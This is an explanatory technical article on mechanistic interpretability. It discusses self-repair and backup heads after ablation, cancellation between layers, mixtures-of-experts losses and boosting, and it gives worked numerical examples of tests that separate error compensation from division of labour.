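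Part of the repair involved no later head or neuron at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the sizes of the stream before and after ablation, and no other component changes, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale restores more than half of the head's contribution.

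Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They advised treating the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount.

A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining repair. When one head near the end of Llama-7B was removed, a single neuron, out of 11,008 in each MLP layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons had been erasing part of the head's output and erased less once the head was removed. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

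### Why a model would repair itself

Nobody removes heads while a language model is in use, so the ability to compensate for a missing one seems to serve no purpose. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first reported backup heads in GPT-2, suspected that dropout was the cause, because a network that loses random units in training needs substitutes for them. McGrath and colleagues found the same ability in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it could still increase it. They speculated that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would also favor backups, but they did not test this.

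Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can reduce the same error, and the earliest one leaves little for the others. If that head is missing, the error is still there when the stream reaches a later head, which can then reduce it.

The best evidence comes from the task on which Wang and colleagues had found the backups. The model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few "name mover" heads copy that name to the output, and the backups take over when the name movers are missing. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups also copy names in other text, even when no heads are missing. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read,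 the backups started copying names in this task too. Other heads reduced their own contribution when their output was added to their input.

The hypothesis does not cover every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that two common types, those that attend to the previous token and those that continue repeated sequences, showed no self-repair. Some tasks also need several different heads to act in a fixed order, so a later head could not perform the whole task alone. Repair by normalisation follows from the arithmetic, so the hypothesis is not needed to explain it.

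Further training can change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which self-repair of one GPT-2 name mover grew steadily as the model trained on the name task, then changed abruptly.

### Opposition in the intact model

Erasure implies that components partly cancel one another even when nothing is missing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing the directions of the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, which means that the second vector cancels a fifth of the first if both are equally long. Layers further apart mostly did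 not oppose each other.

The opposition was absent early in training and developed later. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which showed that the opposition depended directly on the earlier layer. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest parts of a layer's output almost completely and reinforced others.

GPT-2 and Phi were the only families without this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suggested that this might be because their designs include dropout. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which dropout penalised large contributions that cancel each other. But the families also differ in other ways, and other work has found opposing components in GPT-2.

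*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such opposition explains self-repair. In the "Paris" example, halving the head's contribution from 4 to 2 would halve the subtraction from 3 to 1.5, whereas a backup that switched on only after a complete failure would add nothing. Removing the head entirely cannot distinguish a gradual response from a switch, because it tests only one strength.

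Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values for the opposite statement, and measured what later components contributed at each step.

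The contributions changed roughly linearly with signal strength. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. As the signal weakened, 52 of those shifted towards supporting the correct verdict and 16 away from it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. The components' opposition was already present and shrank with the signal, so they did not have to detect a failure.

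This account may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to 4 would remove the information about whether the statement was true. Setting it to 0, a common form of ablation, moves it well past the value for "false". How far past depends on the pair of statements, so the same ablation disturbs the model mildly on some prompts and extremely on others.

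Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task and chose the later components because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because replacing a neuron's value with the opposite one does not necessarily shrink the stream the way removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

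In the single-author preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured the total amount of cancellation. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour, so a net score of 1 would be the difference between about 8 in favour and 7 against.

Most of this cancelling activity was not needed to produce the token. In a small model that Oskin trained, the prediction stayed the same when eight well-chosen components at the final position were kept and all the others there were set to zero. Keeping eight random components never preserved the prediction in 115 attempts. Oskin concludes that most of the opposing contributions are a side effect of carrying and organising information in the stream. The test does not show that removing these contributions is harmless, because the prediction can stay the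 same while its probability changes.

### Testing components in combination

One way to find backups is to remove the main components first. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the name task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified three main name movers and eight backups. Removing all three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

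The method ablates each of the remaining heads twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much their importance grows when the main heads are removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding normalisation fixed raised the 94% figure to 98%, so rescaling did not produce the result.

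The method requires someone to identify the main components in advance. It also performed worse when there was no known set of backups to find. Over twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2, the correlation between its scores and measured repair averaged only 0.12. The backups contributed more as more main heads were removed, which looks more like a gradual response than a switch, but removing whole heads varies the damage only in coarse steps.

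Researchers can also test a head in both directions, by removing its information while the model processes the original prompt and by restoring it while the model processes an altered prompt that lacks it. In the erasure example, removal lowers the score by 1 and restoration raises it by 1, because the later layer subtracts three quarters of the head's contribution either way. In the backup example, removal lowers the score by 1 but restoration raises it by 4, if the backup also lacks the information it needs on the altered prompt.

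Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the difference between the two results measures an interaction, meaning how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. This interaction can be large. For the name task in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation between the head rankings from the two directions was 0.15, compared with 0.996 in GPT-2 Small when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

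Neither removal nor restoration is reliable by itself. Removal underestimates the importance of the backup name movers because the main heads are still working. Restoration shows almost no effect for heads that matter only when certain other heads are active. Effects measured one head at a time also don't sum to the heads' combined effect. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small did less damage to the name task than removing only the 26 heads known to perform it, so with those 26 gone, the other 118 together pushed the output toward the wrong name.

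### Correcting an error or doing ordinary work

The head that adds 4 to the score for "Paris" has a total effect of only 1 because later components subtract 3. Its direct effect of 4 therefore overstates how much the final score depends on the head, while its total effect understates how strongly the head promotes the word in the intact model. We can't tell from either number whether the later subtraction corrects a mistake.

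Whether the later layer is compensating for an error depends on the reference functions. If the head should raise the score only as far as the evidence justifies, and the right amount is 1, the head overshoots and the later layer compensates. But if the head's function is to identify the word, at any strength, and the later layer's function is to set the model's confidence, this is a division of labour.

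Patrawala and colleagues favour an interpretation of the second kind, in which one layer produces several candidate meanings and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates for the size of the number, and the next might keep only "million". They say they have not tested this idea.

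Later layers can also subtract support from a correct answer that earlier layers had already favoured. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied language models that count characters in words. In Qwen2.5-3B, components in the last two layers shifted probability away from the correct count on average, though the results varied widely between examples. The final attention heads accounted for about 9 percentage points, the final MLP layer for about 8 and the MLP layer before it for about 4.

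## How to tell error compensation from division of labour

A layer that reduces support for "Paris" is compensating for an error only if an earlier attention head was supposed to add less. But nobody has specified what most parts of a network are supposed to do.

### Errors as bookkeeping

A thermometer, a module called "find" and an ensemble member have reference functions because someone assigned them a task, whereas a hidden unit, an attention head or a layer has no reference function until a researcher proposes one. Even an assigned task can be disputed. The argument over benign leakage, for example, is about whether a concept score may carry information about anything besides its concept.

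In the kelvin example, the same offset was an error under one pair of reference functions and correct under another. If two offsets cancel on every possible input, measuring the sum gives no reason to prefer either description, so calling the offsets errors is a matter of convention.

A poor choice of what each component should compute can also make a division of labour look like compensation. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, and A supplies x₁ while B supplies x₂. A researcher who assumes that A should do the whole task and B nothing will find an error of −x₂ in A and an error of +x₂ in B that cancels it.

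The choice matters less when the cancellation can fail. Keep the target x₁ + x₂, but let the components output

A = x₁ + 3x₃

B = x₂ − 3x₄

If x₃ and x₄ were equal throughout training, the sum of the components' outputs was always exact. If the system later receives x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, its output is too high by 3. For any pair of reference functions that add up to the target on every input, at least one component must differ from its reference function here, because the sum would be correct if both matched.

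We can't tell from the failure which component is wrong, because three different repairs give the right answer on every input. We could remove the extra term from both components, leave A alone and make B subtract 3x₃, or leave B alone and make A add 3x₄.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built a data set of handwritten digits with a coincidence of this kind. Each class had its own background colour, so every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. They trained some networks to rely on shape and others to rely on colour. All of them scored over 98% on the matched images, so accuracy on data that contain the coincidence cannot show which cue a network uses. If the colours were shuffled, a network that named digits by their colour would be right only about one time in ten.

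Whether this counts as error compensation also depends on where we draw the boundary between components. If we treat A and B as a single component, it outputs x₁ + x₂ + 3(x₃ − x₄). It still fails when x₃ and x₄ differ, but there is no second component to compensate for it.

### Two losses for a group of experts

The loss can indicate which arrangement to expect. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, studied systems in which several networks, called experts, receive the same input. A gating network gives each expert i a weight pᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If expert i outputs oᵢ and the target is d, there are two natural losses:

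blended loss = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²

individual loss = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

With equal weights, these are the joint and independent losses for an ensemble. The individual loss is also the expected squared error if the system picks expert i with probability pᵢ.

Write ō for the weighted average output. Raising oᵢ by a small amount raises ō by pᵢ times that amount, so the slope of the blended loss for expert i is

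−2pᵢ(d − ō)

In the individual loss, only one term contains oᵢ, and its slope is

−2pᵢ(d − oᵢ)

The only difference is that one slope contains the error of the whole group and the other contains the expert's own error. Suppose the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 12 and 4, for an average of 8. These are the slopes:

| Loss | Expert that outputs 12 | Expert that outputs 4 |
|---|---|---|
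| Blended | −2 | −2 |
| Individual | +2 | −6 |

Gradient descent on the blended loss raises both outputs, even though 12 is already too high. If they rise at the same speed, they end at 14 and 6. Training on the individual loss instead lowers the 12 and raises the 4 until both reach 10.

Jacobs and colleagues concluded that the blended loss makes each expert cancel the error the others leave. When one expert changes, that leftover error changes, and so does every other expert's gradient. Under the individual loss, the other experts can affect an expert only through its weight pᵢ, which changes the size of its correction but not the direction.

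With fixed, equal weights, the individual loss would simply train every expert on the whole task. Experts specialise because the gating network learns too. It computes a score for each expert and converts the scores to weights, and the slope of the individual loss with respect to expert i's score is

pᵢ × (expert i's squared error − the weighted average squared error)

An expert that does better than average on an input gains weight on that input. The larger weight gives it a larger correction, which improves it further on similar inputs and raises its weight again. Other experts can gain weight on other inputs.

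The blended loss does not favour a single good expert in this way. If the target is 10 and the experts output 8 and 20, weights of 5/6 and 1/6 make the average exactly 10. The blended loss is then zero, so the system keeps using an expert that is wrong by 10. The individual loss instead moves the weight towards the expert that outputs 8.

For their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss, which trained better:

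−log Σ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²)

The slope of this loss for expert i is −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where hᵢ is that expert's share of the sum. Suppose two equally weighted experts are off by 2 and 3. The individual loss gives slopes of size 2 and 3, so the worse expert changes faster. This loss gives 1.85 and 0.23, so the better expert changes much faster and specialisation starts sooner. The same kind of weighting left some ensemble members with little training. It also left experts unused here. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with almost no weight on any input.

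The task was to recognise four vowels from two resonance frequencies of the voice. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary. In the runs that Jacobs and colleagues illustrated, one expert separated one pair of similar vowels, and two others together separated the other pair. The system classified 90% of the test examples correctly. Ordinary networks reached the same accuracy but needed about twice as many passes through the training data, so accuracy did not reveal the division of labour. Jacobs and colleagues reported no comparison with the blended loss on this task. They argued from the gradients that the blended loss leads to compensation, and measurements of learner collusion came much later.

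*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) extended the task to ten vowels. By the end of training, the gating network nearly always gave almost all the weight to one expert. When the gating network received only the resonance frequencies, it grouped vowels by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity instead, it grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children. In one typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and a different expert handled 87% of the children. Nobody had assigned these jobs, so a researcher could write down the experts' reference functions only after training.

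### Experts in language models

Many language models now contain mixtures of experts, but they use something closer to the blended loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) explain in *EMO* that each layer usually adds up the weighted outputs of a few chosen experts, and the model trains on the result. Their standard model activated 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token. When they kept only the 32 experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on questions about that subject fell by more than 10 points.

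Division of labour could also explain that result. Wang and colleagues found that these experts specialised in low-level features of the text, such as prepositions and punctuation. Text on every subject uses prepositions, so removing three quarters of the experts would do damage even if they had not adapted to one another's errors.

They then trained a second model, EMO, which drew the experts for all the tokens in a document from one shared pool. Its experts specialised in subjects such as health or politics, and removing all but 32 of them lowered the score by only about 1 point. The layers still added up the experts' outputs in the same way, so the damage from removing experts can depend heavily on how they divide the work.

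The experts may also be the wrong components to examine. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts by how much each contributed to the layer's output. For each type of text, such as medicine or code, they selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, but samples of different types shared only 15–24%. The neurons selected for one type were spread across experts that also handled other types. An expert can therefore seem to have no clear speciality even though groups of neurons inside it do.

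Defining a speciality also requires choosing what counts as a subject for a language model, which *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats as an open question. The paper groups the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens into k clusters and treats each cluster as a subject. A cluster might cover biology if k is small, or bees and honey if k is large.

### Five tests on systems with known answers

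To see what different tests detect, we can apply them to three systems whose workings we know. All three have the target x₁ + x₂. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₄ equal x₃ during training. The table gives the average squared error after each change:

| Change | Separate jobs: x₁ and x₂ | Fixed offsets: x₁ + 3 and x₂ − 3 | Matched inputs: x₁ + 3x₃ and x₂ − 3x₄ |
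|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace B with x₂ | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Use B from a run with the opposite signs | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Let x₄ vary independently of x₃ | 0 | 0 | 18 |

*Removal* tests whether the system depends on a component. All three systems do, so removal cannot distinguish compensation from division of labour. The larger error in the last two columns doesn't help in practice, because nobody knows in advance how much error removing a component should cause under division of labour. Self-repair can also hide a component's importance.

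The result also depends on how a component is removed. Researchers often replace it with its average output instead of zero. In the fixed-offset example, this replaces B with −3, which still cancels A's offset, so the error is 1 instead of 10, the same as when the components do separate jobs.

*Replacement by a correct component* is the most direct test, because it should do harm only if another component was offsetting the error. However, it requires a reference function, and an unsuitable one makes division of labour look like error compensation. For example, an engineer who believes that the kelvin conversion should output zero will "correct" it and break a working system.

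If correcting one component makes the output worse on a single input, that is only weak evidence of compensation, because errors sometimes cancel by chance. Suppose two components that never trained together make independent, normally distributed errors of the same average size. Correcting one of them halves the average squared error of their sum, but still makes the output worse on about 35% of inputs. Researchers should therefore average over many inputs and also test correcting both components together, which reduces the error to zero in all three systems. If a system still performs badly after both corrections, other components may depend on the errors, or the reference functions may be wrong.

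Wang and colleagues tried something similar with EMO. They trained a group of 32 experts further on their own, then put them back among the other 96. The full model improved, although it did not perform as well as the 32 retrained experts alone. If the other 96 had mainly been offsetting errors the 32 made before retraining, we would expect the retraining to make the full model worse. The test was preliminary, and the retrained experts had started as part of the same model.

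*Replacing a component with one from another training run* tests for co-adaptation and needs no reference function. But if the two runs happen to make the same errors, the swap works and the test misses the compensation. A failed swap may mean only that the runs put equivalent units in a different order or at a different scale, as in the experiments of Gygli and colleagues. Model stitching can correct for such differences by joining the parts with a trainable layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that networks trained from different random starting weights could be stitched together at any layer with very little loss of accuracy.

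The joining layer can hide real differences too, because it trains on the combined output. Smith and colleagues took the lower layers of a network trained only on plain coloured squares and joined them to the upper layers of a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the joining layer on coloured squares. The combination was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the original digit network on its own task, although its inputs contained no digits. Random noise worked as well, as long as it formed ten clusters. The joining layer only had to convert each cluster into a signal the upper layers would classify as a particular digit.

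*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that joining layers trained on the task produce internal signals unlike any that the upper layers normally receive. By this measure, a layer could even seem more similar to another layer than to itself. One alternative is to train the joining layer to reproduce the normal signals, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that this can penalise differences that later layers ignore. Smith and colleagues add that stitching may fail only because training did not find a good conversion.

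*The correlation of errors* is −1 in the system with matched inputs, because A's error is 3x₃ and B's is −3x₃. It is undefined for fixed offsets, because constant errors have zero variance. The average product of the two errors is more useful, and it is −9 in both systems.

Negative correlations can also arise from the way researchers define the errors. If the two components' outputs add up exactly to the target, and their reference functions do too, any errors must be exact opposites. The researcher who assigned the whole task to A would therefore find a perfect negative correlation even though the components have separate jobs. In an ensemble, the members' deviations from their own average always sum to zero, so if there are only two members, they always deviate in opposite directions. Errors measured from the correct answer do not have to sum to zero.

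Testing under *distribution shift* reveals errors that cancel only because of a coincidence in the training data. It misses fixed offsets, which cancel on any data. It can also suggest compensation where there is none, because a component can fail on unfamiliar inputs on its own.

Examining each component's own error helps to separate these explanations. In training, when x₃ and x₄ were both 1, A was too high by 3 and B was too low by 3. When x₄ changes to 0, A is still too high by 3, but B is now correct. The system fails because B no longer makes the error that offset A's. In an ordinary failure to generalise, a component that was right in training becomes wrong.

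### Measuring interaction

The test results can be combined into a single number. For two components, the usual measure of interaction is

loss with A alone + loss with B alone − loss with both − loss with neither

The interaction between A and B is zero if adding B reduces the loss by the same amount whether or not A is present. Kim and Lim similarly measure what layers compute only in combination, but they compare the layers' contributions instead of the loss.

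For squared error and components whose outputs a and b are added, this measure has a simple form. Expanding the four squares cancels every term except one, which leaves

interaction = −2 × the average of ab

This interaction is 0 for separate jobs and 18 for the other two systems. It only measures how strongly the outputs oppose each other, so it can't reliably separate compensation from division of labour without a reference function. Suppose a system predicts a shop's profit, and one component outputs revenue of 100 while the other outputs costs as −90. The interaction is 18,000, although both components are right.

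A measure based on repairs avoids this problem:

loss with neither repaired − loss with only A repaired − loss with only B repaired + loss with both repaired

If repairing a component removes its error, this equals twice the average product of the two errors. It is −18 for the fixed offsets and the matched inputs, and 0 for both separate jobs and the shop. A negative value means that the errors tend to cancel. To calculate it, researchers need correct versions of both components, so they need reference functions. Removing components alone does not provide this information.

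Nushi and colleagues' captioning repairs came close to such a measurement, and their nearly additive gains correspond to an interaction near zero.

In a network with more than two components, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages the removal measure over every possible set of the others. With eight components, each pair has 64 such sets. The average can hide the fact that two components help each other in some sets and interfere with each other in others.

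### Boosting

In boosting, each new learner fits the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose the target is 10 and the first learner outputs 7. The first learner is then frozen, and the second is trained to output 3 so that the two sum to 10.

This looks like compensation on most of the tests. If an engineer improves the first learner until it outputs 10, the sum rises from 10 to 13. If another run produced learners that output 8 and 2, pairing the first learner from one run with the second from the other gives 9 or 11. The second learner may also fail on new data if the first one's errors change there.

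The compensation is deliberate, so it can equally be called a division of labour. The first learner makes the best prediction it can, the second predicts the remaining error, and both work correctly. Either way, the practical advice is to retrain the later learners after changing an earlier one.

A clearer difference between boosting and joint training is that the dependence in boosting runs one way. The first learner trained alone, so its output of 7 is a useful prediction without the second learner, while the second learner's output of 3 is useless without the first. The first learner is also frozen, so the second cannot make it worse, whereas the blended loss moved an expert's output from 12 to 14 when the target was 10.

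Wu and colleagues described models whose compatibility error can rise after a repair. These models have no such order, and neither was trained to correct the other.

### Pieces of a fine-tuned language model

*ReGRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models with a method that resembles boosting. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small update to add to them. In *ReGRA*, the update to each weight matrix is a sum of eight simple pieces.

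ReGRA trains one such update and freezes it. It then calculates the gradient of the loss and removes the part that lies in directions the first update already uses. It starts a second update of eight pieces from the strongest remaining directions and trains it on the task with the first update in place. A penalty discourages the two updates from overlapping. On six sets of mathematics problems, the language model Llama-3-8B averaged 72.1% with ReGRA and 71.6% with a single update of 16 pieces.

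Li and colleagues tested how the eight pieces of the second update worked together by adding each one separately to the model with the first update. Only three raised average accuracy, by 2.91, 1.27 and 0.56 points. The complete second update raised it by 1.27 points, less than the best piece did alone.

With the complete second update, the model solved 391 problems it had previously got wrong. For each of 359 of these, at least one piece of the update was enough by itself, while the other 32 required a combination. On a programming test, the model solved 15 new problems with the complete update, and 9 of those with single pieces.

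The 359 problems show that a combination was often unnecessary, but not that the pieces worked independently in the complete update. A piece that solves a problem alone may add nothing when the others are present. Some of the successes may also be luck. The six sets contain about 4,000 problems, so if the gain of 1.27 points was similar across them, it amounts to a net gain of roughly 50 problems. The model must then have failed around 340 problems after the update that it had solved before. With so many answers changing in both directions, a model given eight different small changes would probably solve some extra problems by chance.

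The 32 problems could have arisen without any interaction, though they might seem the clearest evidence of it. Suppose the right answer needs 1 more point of score to overtake a wrong one, and two pieces each add 0.6. Neither piece solves the problem alone, but together they do, even though their effects on the score just add. The pieces could also be compensating, with one raising the scores of both the right answer and a wrong one, and another lowering the wrong one again. Counts of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish these cases.

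Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much each piece contributes to the complete update, and each result comes from a single run. They did remove pieces one at a time from an ordinary update made of 16 pieces. For the language model Qwen3-8B, removing the strongest piece lowered mathematics accuracy by 8.03 points. Most other removals had much smaller effects, and some slightly improved the score.

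Testing all 256 combinations of the eight pieces on the 32 problems and scoring the answers would show which pieces depend on one another. To decide whether one piece corrects another's error, researchers would also need a reference function for a single piece, which Li and colleagues did not propose.
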